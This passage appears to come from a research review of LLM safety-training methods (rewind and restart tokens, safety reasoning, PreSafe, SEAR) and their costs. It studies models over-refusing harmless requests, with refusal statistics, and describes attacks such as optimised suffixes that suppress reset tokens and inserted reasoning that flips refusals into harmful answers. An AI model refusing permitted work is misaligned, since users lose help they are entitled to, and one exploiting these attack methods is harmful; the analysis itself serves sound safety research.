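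How the researchers chose the final models may also have encouraged restarts. They trained each model with many combinations of settings (up to 20 for preference training alone) and kept the version that was safest on the test portion of the safety data. A version that restarts at the slightest sign of unsafe output scores well on this measure. A developer could instead choose, among the versions that are safe enough, the one that restarts least on harmless prompts, which would require one more test set.

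The mix of training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues used 12,260 general pairs and 1,367 safety pairs, close to their target of 90:10. In a preliminary experiment, a 50:50 mix made the model much less helpful, but they give no figures. The loss could have come from more restarts, more refusals without a restart, or worse answers. They also don't say whether they reached the even split by adding safety data or removing general data, and removing general data could by itself make a model less helpful. Using mostly general data is still a sensible starting point, but the result doesn't show that 90:10 is the best ratio or that it prevents false triggers.

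### A reward that penalises needless rewinds

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF), Sel and colleagues penalise needless corrections directly. A language model that they call the critic reads each response and looks for violations. The reward depends on its verdict and on whether the model rewound:

| What the model does | Critic finds a violation | Critic finds none |
|---|---|---|
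| Does not rewind | −1 | +1 |
| Rewinds, and the new text is safe, coherent and useful | +1 | −0.5 |
| Rewinds, and the new text fails on any of these | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The table implies a threshold for doubtful cases. Let *p* be the probability that the critic will call the latest passage a violation, and *s* the probability that the replacement will be good enough. If the rest of the answer is safe, the expected rewards are:

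no rewind: 1 − 2*p*

rewind: *p* × (1.2*s* − 0.2) − 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

Rewinding has the higher expected reward when *p* is greater than 1.5 ÷ (2.3 + 1.2*s*):

| Chance that the replacement is good | Rewinding pays when the chance of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 0% | 65% |

The reward therefore favours keeping text unless a violation is about as likely as not. With a 10% chance of a violation, keeping the text earns 0.8 on average, while rewinding earns −0.35 even if the replacement is certain to be good. This should protect harmless requests fairly well. A stricter developer could score a needless rewind at −1 instead of −0.5. For a model that always writes good replacements, this would raise the chance of a violation above which rewinding earns more from 43% to 50%.

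The model learns to predict the critic's verdict, so if the critic often called harmless passages violations, the training would reward needless rewinds with +1. Sel and colleagues tested the critic on 100 hand-made pairs of prompts and responses, and it was right about 98% of the time. But they classify 43 pairs as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, which adds up to 100, so apparently every pair contained a violation. The test therefore shows that the critic finds violations, but not how often it flags harmless text. When they repeated the training with a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, the model was nearly as safe, but they don't report whether it made more needless rewinds.

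The critic's instructions also define violations broadly. In one worked example, an answer about good leaders contains the phrase "a man who works really hard", and the critic changes "man" to "person". In another, it marks a sentence that calls a nurse "she". The training data contain violations from 18 categories, including politics, finance, religion and legal matters, inserted under instructions to make them as subtle as possible. A model that learned all of this perfectly could still withdraw sentences that many users would consider fine. An evaluator counting false triggers should write down a definition of "unsafe" before labelling, because the developer's definition may be much wider than the operator's.

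*BSAFE*, Sel and colleagues' earlier paper on partial rewinds, suggests a way to address such disagreements without further training. Each policy has its own rewind token, so an operator can make one kind of rewind less likely without changing the others. The paper's example is a medical researcher, for whom a rule against giving medical information would be a nuisance. RLBF also has a separate token for each category, so the same adjustment is possible there. Neither paper tests how many needless rewinds this adjustment prevents.

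If the model does not rewind, a safe answer earns the full +1, with no separate check that it is useful. Taken literally, this would reward refusing a harmless request as much as answering it fully. The critic is also instructed to correct very poor responses, such as a refusal to answer a normal question, which partly reduces this problem. How consistently it did so is unknown, because the validation that Sel and colleagues describe covered only violations.

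### Worse answers without a retraction

Training can make a model less helpful even when the model never retracts anything. BSAFE's first evaluation missed this problem. Sel and colleagues had a larger model, Gemma2 27B, write 128,000 questions and answers at a high temperature of 1.5. Each answer had a normal beginning, one or more harmful sentences and a safe replacement for each of them. To preserve the models' other skills, they added a general instruction dataset and the training sets of the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

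They then measured usefulness only with GSM8K and MATH, where scores stayed within half a percentage point of the ordinary models'. This was a weak test because it included no open-ended questions and the models had just been trained on problems from the same two collections.

While preparing RLBF, Sel and colleagues used LMSYS, a benchmark of chat requests, to test a model trained on BSAFE data. Gemini 2.0, a stronger model, compared its answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The BSAFE-trained model won 28.2% of the comparisons and lost 71.8%. Sel and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, which they found generic and of lower quality, so the model learned to imitate mediocre answers along with the rewinds. They don't report how many of the compared answers contained a rewind, so rewinds could have caused some of the loss, but poor training answers would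 affect every response.

Their solution, BSAFE+, is to have the model answer requests from chat datasets before they train it, and then insert the harmful passages into those answers. Because the model learns to imitate text that it could have written anyway, the training is less likely to change its style or lower its quality.

With BSAFE+ data, the trained model won 49.4% of comparisons and the ordinary model won 50.6%. Sel and colleagues don't state the number of comparisons, but with 1,000, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no loss or a small one. The improvement over 28.2% is far too large to be chance in a test of that size. These figures describe only the supervised stage. Sel and colleagues don't give a comparable win rate for the model after reinforcement learning.

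Sel and colleagues' formula for BSAFE+ training examples puts the request and the safe beginning of the answer in the input but leaves out the harmful passage, and the target starts with the rewind command. A developer who reproduced BSAFE+ by following this literally would teach the model to rewind after safe text and delete good words. The omission is probably a slip in the notation, because the model has to see the harmful passage to count its tokens for the command. The passage belongs in the input, where the model reads it without learning to write it.

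Zhang and colleagues' models show no clear loss of this kind. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the restarting Llama model scored higher than its baseline (7.12 vs. 6.68) and the restarting Gemma model scored lower (4.96 vs. 5.20). With only 80 questions, both differences could easily be noise.

### Missing measurements and the cost of training

Sel and colleagues measured the usefulness of the finished RLBF versions of Gemma2 9B and Llama 3 8B on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (reasoning), GSM8K and MATH. Every score was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary model's. They take this as a sign that the model behaves normally on harmless requests and rewinds mainly when there is a violation.

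The benchmarks don't support the second half of that claim. Sel and colleagues report neither a false-trigger rate nor an over-refusal rate, and they ran none of the test sets built for over-refusal. Their training data also make false rewinds unusually unlikely in mathematics. The instructions for inserting harmful passages tell the generating model to decline if the request is about coding or mathematics, so the trained model has hardly any reason to connect such answers with rewinds.

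There is good evidence that many rewinds on harmful requests are useful. When Sel and colleagues prevented one of their models from producing rewind commands, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer rose from 1% to 18%. That is a much larger increase than Zhang and colleagues saw when they suppressed restarts, from about 1.5% to 3%. But without the total number of rewinds, nobody can calculate what share was unnecessary. That share should be easy to obtain, since the critic must judge whether each rewind was needed to assign the −0.5 penalty during training. A count on harmless requests held out from training would be even more informative.

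Training is done once and took Sel and colleagues 800 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 0.03 GPU-seconds per request when spread over 100 million requests. They don't specify whether the 800 hours include running the critic or generating the 300,000 training examples. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models would probably need more compute.

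## Refusals of harmless requests after safety reasoning

Safety reasoning can help a model recognise a harmless request, but it can also lead the model to refuse one it would otherwise have answered. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The model had trained on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model checks the request against a safety policy before answering. Another model that had learned to structure its reasoning differently recognised the harmless intent and answered.

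### How a doubt grows into a refusal

To give an invented example, a model's reasoning about the earlier question of how to kill a Linux process might start with the right commands, move to the violent meaning of "kill", then to a rule against helping with violence, and end with the conclusion that it is safer to decline. No single step is absurd, but once the doubt about violence is in the text, every later step builds on it.

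Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, call this the snowball effect. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, before and after STAR-1 training. They used harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes some written in the style of jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored each reasoning step from 1 (refusing or breaking off) to 5 (actively helpful). Among refusals whose reasoning began with a score of at least 4, the first steps averaged above 4.5, but scores often fell below 2 in the second half of the reasoning.

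The decline is expected, because the responses were selected for starting well and ending badly. Its gradual slope does not establish that individual responses changed gradually, since the average would also slope gently downwards if each response switched abruptly from helping to refusing at a different point. The share of wrong refusals that began helpfully is not reported, so an unknown number may have been refusals from the first step.

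A more direct test would be to insert a doubt into the reasoning about a harmless request and count how often the model then refuses. Zhu and colleagues ran the reverse test on harmful requests. They took 150 chains of reasoning that had led to a refusal, inserted a thought in favour of helping, and had each model continue from there. The STAR-1 model then gave a harmful answer in 54.7% of cases, so an inserted thought often does change its response, at least when the thought favours compliance.

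Zhu and colleagues attribute these refusals to training examples that show only flawless reasoning. The reasoning in the STAR-1 examples is safe throughout, so a model trained to imitate them gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. If safety concerns appear in training almost only in examples that end in a refusal, the model will most likely also refuse when it raises a concern by mistake. Training for full restarts has a similar weakness.

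### How large the effect is

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. The original model refused 4 of them (1.6%). A version trained with STAR-1 refused 91 (36.4%), and a version trained with SafePath refused 103 (41.2%). These increases are too large to be explained by chance.

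SafePath trains the model on a short safety primer and mixes in harmless examples, according to a summary in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). Harmless examples evidently don't prevent over-refusal by themselves. Whether they look dangerous probably matters, because ordinary requests give the model no practice at recognizing that a dangerous-looking request is harmless.

Other studies have found smaller increases, and some have found larger ones. Zhu and colleagues tested several training sets besides STAR-1. SafeChain consists of long safety reasoning written by a stronger model, UnsafeChain turns failed refusals into safe examples, and RealSafe-R1 is a finished model whose developers used 15,000 examples. *STAR-S* (2026) proposes a method for models to teach themselves to reason about safety rules and includes results for a model twice the size.

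| Model | Safety training | XSTest refusals before | XSTest refusals after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SafePath | 1.6% | 41.2% | Fu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 1.6% | 36.4% | Fu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | STAR-1 | 16.8% | 42.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | SafeChain | 16.8% | 28.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | UnsafeChain | 16.8% | 24.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
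| DeepSeek-R1-7B | RealSafe-R1 | 16.8% | 66.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | STAR-1 | 10.8% | 26.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | SafeChain | 10.8% | 15.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | STAR-1 | 10.4% | 14.4% | *STAR-S* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | RealSafe-R1 | 10.4% | 18.8% | *STAR-S* |

The two 7-billion-parameter models in the table appear to be the same model under different names, yet before safety training it refused 1.6% of the questions in one study and 16.8% in the other. Zhu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, which may explain part of the gap, and different generation settings could explain more. The two studies found fairly similar increases in refusals from STAR-1, 35 percentage points in one and 25 in the other.

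STAR-1 raises the 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate by only 4 points. On 250 questions this is about ten more refusals, which could be partly chance. A larger model may be better at telling a dangerous request from one that only looks dangerous. But STAR-1 also raised refusals less in Qwen3-4B than in the 7-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the whole explanation. An operator can't assume that one model's over-refusal rate will hold for another model with the same training.

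The models that refused more harmless questions were also safer. Fu and colleagues' main test splits a harmful request into fragments, so its purpose becomes clear only when the fragments are combined. The original model avoided fulfilling the request in 34% of cases, the STAR-1 version in 55% and the SafePath version in 82%. SafePath refused only slightly more harmless questions than STAR-1 and was much safer, so an operator who compared the two on XSTest alone would wrongly choose STAR-1.

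### Evidence that reflection reduces refusals

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect. They fine-tuned 15 pretrained models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals. In one version of the data, each refusal came with a short reflection on the request, while the baseline had the same refusals without the reflections.

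The models that had learned to reflect refused far fewer harmless requests. The table gives averages over the 15 models, calculated from Si and colleagues' results:

| Training on refusals | Refused, XSTest harmless | Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | Complied, harmful requests (MaliciousInstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 26% | 49% | 4% |
| With reflections by the model itself | 15% | 40% | 6% |
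| With reflections by GPT-4 | 9% | 35% | 4% |

Reflections written by GPT-4 worked better than the models' own and barely reduced safety. The models' own reflections slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, so part of their benefit may have come from making the models more willing to answer requests in general.

Another experiment varied the share of refusals that included a reflection. As the share rose from none to all, Llama-2-7B refused fewer and fewer harmless questions. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, the model without reflections refused. The model with reflections in half of its refusals didn't refuse, but it gave little help, advising against killing the process and suggesting restarting the computer. The model with reflections in all of its refusals identified this as a programming question and gave the `kill` command.

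Without any further training, Si and colleagues also added a system prompt instruction telling five existing chat models to explain the question step by step before answering. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 48% to 32% for Gemma1-7B and from 14% to 6% for Llama-3-8B, while compliance with harmful questions stayed at about 1%. An operator can test this in an afternoon, although the explanation adds tokens to every answer.

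These results don't contradict Fu and colleagues' as much as they seem to, because the baselines differ. Fu and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training, so they measured the combined effect of the refusals and the reasoning. Si and colleagues trained both of their models on the same refusals, so they measured only what the reflection added. Refusal training could easily raise over-refusal by 30 points and reflection then lower it by 15. The resulting model would over-refuse more than the original model but less than one trained on refusals alone.

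Results for DirectRefusal support this reading. This training set pairs harmful requests with a fixed, very short thought and an immediate refusal. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest questions after DirectRefusal training. A model that reasons about each request and wrongly refuses 40% is an improvement on that.

The training data could also explain some of the disagreement. Nine in ten of Si and colleagues' examples were ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, while the STAR-1 set seems to contain only harmful requests (Zhu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a separate companion set). The reasoning also differed in style. Si and colleagues had the models imitate five example reflections, all about harmless requests, that simply restate what the user wants. Restating the request probably helps a model notice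 that "kill" refers to a program, whereas checking the request against a list of prohibitions may draw more attention to the word itself. Neither study tests this directly, although Si and colleagues found, on five questions, that refusals depended less on words such as "kill" after reflection training.

Larger models don't always end up refusing fewer harmless questions. Si and colleagues write that size helps within a family, and this is true of Llama 2. But with GPT-4's reflections, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still refused 14% of the harmless questions, down from 33%, while the 8-billion-parameter version refused 8%, down from 22%.

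The developers of deliberative alignment, which includes written safety specifications in training, also claim that safety reasoning reduces both errors at once. Si and colleagues cite the developers' 2024 paper (Guan and colleagues) as finding that the method increased resistance to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. This is plausible, since a model that has learned the text of a rule could also learn where the rule stops applying. Readers would need to know which model was the baseline and how many harmless requests with full answers the training included to judge the claim.

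Users can switch extended reasoning on and off in some deployed models, so a developer can publish refusal rates for harmless requests in both modes, for instance in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model). Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them measures the effect of reasoning at answer time but not the effect of safety training, which applies to both. The figures also depend on the developer's own prompts, system prompt and judge, which makes comparisons between two modes of one model more reliable than comparisons between models from different developers. If the developer tested the finished product, a separate safety filter may have blocked some requests before they reached the model.

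### Practice at dismissing a false alarm

Zhu and colleagues address this problem by showing the model reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. Each of their "hesitation-correction" examples begins with a harmless request and a helpful chain of reasoning. A stronger model, the teacher, inserts a passage that misidentifies the request as harmful and concludes that the model should refuse. The teacher then adds a correction explaining that the request is harmless, and the original reasoning continues to a full answer. For the Linux question, the teacher might insert a concern about violence, followed by a correction explaining that a process is a running program.

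In a second kind of example, the request is harmful, and the reasoning drifts towards helping before it identifies the danger and returns to a refusal. The full AdvChain training set has 800 of these examples and 200 hesitation-correction examples. The total of 1,000 is the same as in the STAR-1 set.

After AdvChain training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 18.0% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 16.8% before any safety training and 42.0% with STAR-1. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, it refused 12.7%, compared with 10.4% before safety training and 33.3% with STAR-1. Qwen3-4B refused 12.5% of harmless XSTest questions after AdvChain training, up from 10.8%. These increases over the original models are small enough to be due to chance, so AdvChain may have avoided nearly all of the over-refusal that safety training usually adds.

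The 7-billion-parameter AdvChain model did not become less safe in exchange. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 4.5%, compared with 8.0% for STAR-1 and 51.0% for the original model. RealSafe-R1 gave harmful answers to only 2.0%, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless XSTest questions.

It is less clear that the corrected hesitations caused the drop in refusals. The 200 harmless requests in AdvChain's training data come from STAR-1's companion set, which the STAR-1 model in the comparison was apparently not trained on. Training on the same 200 requests with helpful answers and no hesitation might have reduced refusals just as much. Zhu and colleagues found that a higher proportion of hesitation-correction examples led to fewer wrong refusals and more successful attacks. This shows that the harmless examples matter, but any harmless requests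 that resemble harmful ones could have had the same effect.

Developers can try the plain version first with less compute, because it needs no teacher model to write doubts and corrections. The FalseReject training set already contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If over-refusal stays high, training on doubts that are then corrected is a reasonable next step.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

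Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to settle the question before the model has written any reasoning. They noticed that DeepSeek-R1 models resist jailbreaks well with reasoning switched off and poorly with it on. Their method, PreSafe, transfers the better judgement to the reasoning mode in a few steps:

1. A small classifier learns to predict which requests a safer model refuses. The safer model can be the same one with its reasoning switched off.
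2. The classifier estimates, for each training request, the probability that the safer model would refuse it.
3. A temporary extra layer tries to predict this probability from the main model's internal representation of the request, before any reasoning. The prediction errors also adjust the main model's weights, which trains it to register danger early.
4. At the same time, the model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about harmless ones.

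The developer then discards the classifier and the extra layer, so the finished model needs no additional computation and can refuse without using any reasoning tokens. However, the classifier may copy the safer model's mistakes. If that model refuses questions about killing computer processes, the main model will learn to refuse them too, with no later reasoning that could reverse the refusal.

Chen and colleagues compared PreSafe with SafeChain and with R2D (Reasoning-to-Defend), which trains models to use safety-aware reasoning as a defence against jailbreaks. They trained six models with each method. On the same 500 ordinary and 313 harmful prompts as in the F1 example earlier, the refusal rates, averaged over the six models, were:

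| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 51.9% |
| SafeChain | 6.6% | 45.4% or 54.7% |
| R2D | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| PreSafe | 10.4% | 94.7% |

SafeChain has two figures because Chen and colleagues' results conflict. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share that it fails to refuse should add up to 100%, and they do in the other rows. For SafeChain, the two shares are identical for each of the six models (both are 45.2% for the first), so one set must be a copying error. Chen and colleagues also write that SafeChain reduces refusals of harmless requests, which is true on average, but it raised them in two of the six models.

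PreSafe does better than R2D on both averages. R2D has a high refusal rate on harmless requests, even though these requests don't look dangerous. One R2D model refused 71.8% of them.

R2D and SafeChain are much harder to rank. R2D beats SafeChain on Chen and colleagues' F1 score for all six models, but that score does not count harmless requests that the model answers. SafeChain makes fewer mistakes on the same 813 prompts. It makes about 175 or 204 on average, depending on which of its figures is right, while R2D makes about 263, most of them wrong refusals.

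In real use, the ranking depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad it is to answer one. Let *w* be the number of wrongly refused harmless requests that would be as bad as one answered harmful request. The cost per request is then:

harmless share × harmless refusal rate + harmful share × *w* × (1 − harmful refusal rate)

With the earlier invented traffic, in which 0.5% of requests are harmful, R2D is the better choice only if *w* is above roughly 180 to 220. PreSafe is better than SafeChain if *w* is above about 15 to 19, and better than no safety training if *w* is above 6 or 7. An operator whose model could help someone build a weapon might put *w* in the thousands. For a homework helper whose worst output is a rude joke, *w* could be below 10, and even PreSafe's extra 1.4 points of refusals might outweigh its safety benefit.

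The comparison tested only ordinary instructions and left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where refusals after safety reasoning are most likely. PreSafe's over-refusal rate on those requests could be much higher than 10%. A quick decision before any reasoning may be especially likely to react to single words. Some of the refusals that Chen and colleagues counted may also be unrelated to safety, since even the untrained models declined 9% of these ordinary instructions.

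Without the extra layer, 53.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against one model, compared with 18.8% for the full method. The paper does not report how often the version without the layer refused harmless requests, so the layer's effect on over-refusal remains unclear.

### Separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer

A more radical remedy is to have the model think through the harmful reading of a request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that safety-trained models often avoid unsafe interpretations and refuse by default. Working out what a harmful answer would involve should help a model recognize that a harmless request doesn't call for one. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters.

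SEAR uses reinforcement learning with three rewards. On harmful prompts, one reward rises with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a cap, and another rises with the safety of the final answer. On harmless prompts, the third reward scores the whole response for helpfulness. In one example, the model starts planning in its reasoning how to blackmail someone, then stops and gives a plain refusal as its answer.

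For harmful prompts, adding the reward for harmful reasoning to the reward for safe answers did not work. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, so the model could raise its total only by making the reasoning more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. When the researchers left out responses whose answers already had the top safety score, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to go together. The method worked only when the reward for harmful reasoning applied to the reasoning tokens and the reward for safety to the answer tokens.

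The results combine two rates. *D* is the share of attacks that the model withstood, and *C* is the share of harmless look-alikes that it did not refuse, averaged over XSTest and two other sets. The combined score is:

√((*D*² + *C*²) ÷ 2)

SEAR scored 0.930. A model trained on the same data but rewarded only for the final outcome scored 0.892, and TARS-7B, an earlier and much larger model, scored 0.909. The comparison with the outcome-only model is fair because both models had the same starting point and each score is an average of four training runs.

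The score is a poor measure of over-refusal, though. A model that refuses everything would withstand every attack and still score 0.71. Squaring the rates also rewards imbalance, so a model with rates of 100% and 60% scores higher than one with 80% on both. A model that scores 0.930 could be refusing anywhere from 0% to 15% of the harmless look-alikes, and one that scores 0.892 could be refusing up to 23%. The paper plots the two rates separately, but its main text states only the combined score. Anyone who wants to use the method should measure the compliance rates, or at least read them off the plot.

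Operators who normally show users the model's reasoning would also have to hide or filter SEAR's, because it may contain the beginnings of a blackmail plan even when the answer is a refusal.

### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model to be safer can also make it worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in their paper *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses:

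| Training | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests difficult science. After DirectRefusal training, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its average score was below the 40.8% of the ordinary model it was built from. The fixed, short thoughts in the training data may have taught it to stop thinking early. SafeChain's loss is much smaller and partly uncertain, since AIME24 has only 30 problems and a drop from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers.

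All the training examples were harmful requests, and mixing in mathematics problems would probably reduce the loss. The loss also varies with the model. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, but it lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making its answers any safer.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related model and therefore resembled the DeepSeek model's own writing. *ThinkSafe* extends this idea by having the model write its own safety reasoning when instructed to refuse. A separate safety model filters the results, and the original model trains on what is left. BSAFE+ uses the same principle for partial rewinds.

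The method in *ThinkSafe* lowered the average reasoning score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only from 67.7% to 67.6%. STAR-1 lowered it to 64.5%, SafeChain to 64.1%, and SafeKey, another method that trains safe reasoning, to 62.9%. But STAR-1 did better on the paper's safety average, which combines harmful answers and wrong refusals. It scored 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for the *ThinkSafe* method (lower is better), so developers using this model still have to choose between accuracy and safety. On Qwen3-8B, the *ThinkSafe* method cut the safety average from 19.6% to 4.5%, and reasoning scores stayed close to the original or improved.

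AdvChain also lowers math and coding scores only slightly. Its 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on MATH500 but lost 2.0 on AIME24 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Qwen3-4B lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on each test. Zhu and colleagues describe the scores as on par with the originals, which is fair for any single result, although five of the six fell.

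## Tokens and delay from discarded text

A retraction adds tokens and delay even when the final answer is good. Of the retraction methods described above, only the full restart has a timing experiment, which Zhang and colleagues ran on their Llama-3-8B model.

### The timing experiment

The restarting model and its baseline answered the usual 1,033 harmful prompts on a single H100, using vLLM to imitate a production server. The run was repeated with a logit bias of 0, −5, −10, −15 and −20 on the reset token. The share of unsafe answers, the time to the first token that was not later discarded, and the effective throughput were recorded for each setting.

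Without a bias, the model took about a second longer on average than the baseline to produce the first token it kept, and its effective throughput was about 12% lower. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay and the throughput loss, and left the model about as safe. More negative biases made it steadily less safe, and at −20 it gave about twice as many unsafe answers as without a bias. A positive bias didn't improve safety, because the model was already very likely to reset.

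These figures come from prompts on which the model restarts about half the time. On the ordinary OpenAssistant prompts, Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss of throughput and only a small average delay, but the model could still have restarted on a fair number of them. If each restart added two seconds, an average delay of 0.05 seconds would mean that the model restarted on one answer in 40.

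Effective throughput can also be misleading on harmful prompts, because it counts any text that reaches the user. In the violent manifesto example, the baseline generates well over 200 tokens of manifesto, all of which count as delivered. The restarting model has lower effective throughput, even though it generates fewer than 40 tokens in total.

### What the average hides

The one-second average covers all the prompts, but only 49.9% of the answers restarted. If the other answers lost no time, the delay per restart was:

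1 second ÷ 0.499 ≈ 2 seconds

This assumes that the model restarted as often in the timing run as in the safety test, and that answers without a restart arrived as quickly as the baseline's. The second assumption is weaker because, when a server handles many requests at once, drafts it later discards take up capacity and may delay queued requests. Restarted answers would then have been delayed by somewhat less than two seconds each, and the others would have been delayed too.

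The throughput loss gives a rough idea of how long the drafts were. If every token takes the same work, a 12% loss means that the server discarded 12 of every 100 tokens it generated, or about 0.136 tokens for each token it delivered. Since only half of the answers restarted, each restart discarded about 27% of the length of an average final answer:

| Average final answer (invented) | Tokens discarded per restart | Speed at which they take 2 seconds |
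|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | about 27 | about 14 tokens per second |
| 300 tokens | about 82 | about 41 tokens per second |

Both speeds are low for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, so the server was probably processing many requests at once. The same restarts would take less time on a less busy server. The share of discarded tokens is therefore a better starting point than the one-second delay for predicting the overhead on other hardware.

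The timing run apparently used temperature 0, like the main safety test. At higher temperatures the model would probably write more unsafe drafts and restart more often, so the delay could be longer.

### Making restarts rarer with a logit bias

Adding a bias *b* to a token's score multiplies the odds of that token by e^*b*. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148, −10 divides them by about 22,000, and −20 by about 485 million. At temperature 0, a model with a bias of −5 resets only where the reset token would otherwise be more than 148 times as likely as any other token.

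At temperature 1, the same biases change the chance of a reset at a given position as follows:

| Chance without a bias | With −5 | With −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% |

A bias of −5 therefore prevents nearly all of the doubtful resets and keeps most of those the model was almost certain to make. It also makes accidental resets at higher temperatures rarer. In the earlier example, the share of 300-token answers with a reset falls from about 0.3% to about 0.002%.

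The experiment also offers indirect evidence about false triggers. At temperature 0, the text is the same up to the first reset, so a negative bias can postpone or prevent a restart but can't make it happen earlier. Any remaining restart discards at least as many tokens as before, so the drop in delay at −5 must come from fewer restarts. Because safety hardly changed, most of the restarts that disappeared were probably unnecessary.

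Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the −5 setting on plain harmful prompts, where the baseline is already safe about 95% of the time. They don't report it for jailbreaks, where the model depends much more on its resets, so it would be risky to conclude that the setting doesn't reduce safety.

One of their attacks adds a string to the prompt that a program has optimised both to make a harmful answer likely and to push the chance of a reset below about 0.7% at every token. This attack succeeded on 21.0% of prompts against the restarting Llama model and 27.5% against Gemma, compared with 73.0% and 82.0% for the baselines. A bias of −5 on the reset token would make the attack easier. At temperature 0, an attacker normally has to make some other token more likely than the reset token. With the bias, the attacker only has to keep the reset token from being more than 148 times as likely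 as its closest rival.

An operator should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests with the bias that the finished service will use. The operator also has to protect the reset token from users, because Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can neither write it in a prompt nor change its bias. If callers can set logit biases, the operator has to block changes to the reset token's bias.

### Three ways to discard the same mistake

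A logit bias changes how often the model retracts text, while the form of the command determines how much each retraction wastes. Suppose a model is writing a 500-token answer. After 400 good tokens it writes 20 unsafe ones and notices immediately. The replacement is also 20 tokens long, and another 80 tokens complete the answer. Each token takes 25 milliseconds. The three methods compare as follows:

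| Method | Wasted tokens | Tokens generated in total | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart, whole answer rewritten | 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 | 921 | 10.5 s |
| Repeat the passage and replace it (BSAFE) | 20 + 20 + 2 = 42 | 542 | 1.05 s |
| Name the number of tokens to delete (RLBF) | 20 + 2 = 22 | 522 | 0.55 s |

If *g* is the number of good tokens before the violation and *v* is the length of the violation, the waste, including command tokens, is:

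- full restart: *g* + *v* + 1
- repeat and replace: 2*v* + 2
- rewind by count: *v* + 2

The restart's disadvantage comes entirely from *g*, the good text before the violation. If the answer is unsafe from its first token, a restart wastes one token fewer than a rewind. A restart also wastes fewer tokens than BSAFE's format as long as the good text is no longer than the violation. If the model detects a violation late, the extra tokens it has written count as part of *v*, and each one adds two wasted tokens in BSAFE's format but only one in the other two.

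The choice between rewinding and restarting thus depends on where violations occur, and an experiment by Sel and colleagues gives some evidence. When they blocked all rewinds, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 18%, but when they blocked only those in the middle of an answer, it rose to just 7%. Rewinds elsewhere were therefore enough for 11 of the 17 percentage points of protection. Sel and colleagues don't define the middle, but if most of the other rewinds came near the start, restarting in those cases would have discarded about as much text as rewinding. In a long answer to a harmless request, such as pages of code with one offensive comment, the violation is more likely to come late, so rewinding saves far more text.

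Restarts may also work less well when a violation comes late in an answer. In their paper on BSAFE, Sel and colleagues tested Gemma2 9B on 100 answers that began normally and then turned toxic. The ordinary instruction-tuned model continued unsafely in 52% of cases, a model with an earlier reset method by Qi and colleagues in 45%, and the BSAFE model in 9%. The gap between 45% and 9% is too large to be chance, but it probably overstates BSAFE's advantage because BSAFE's training examples had the same structure as the test, with harmful text in the middle of a good answer.

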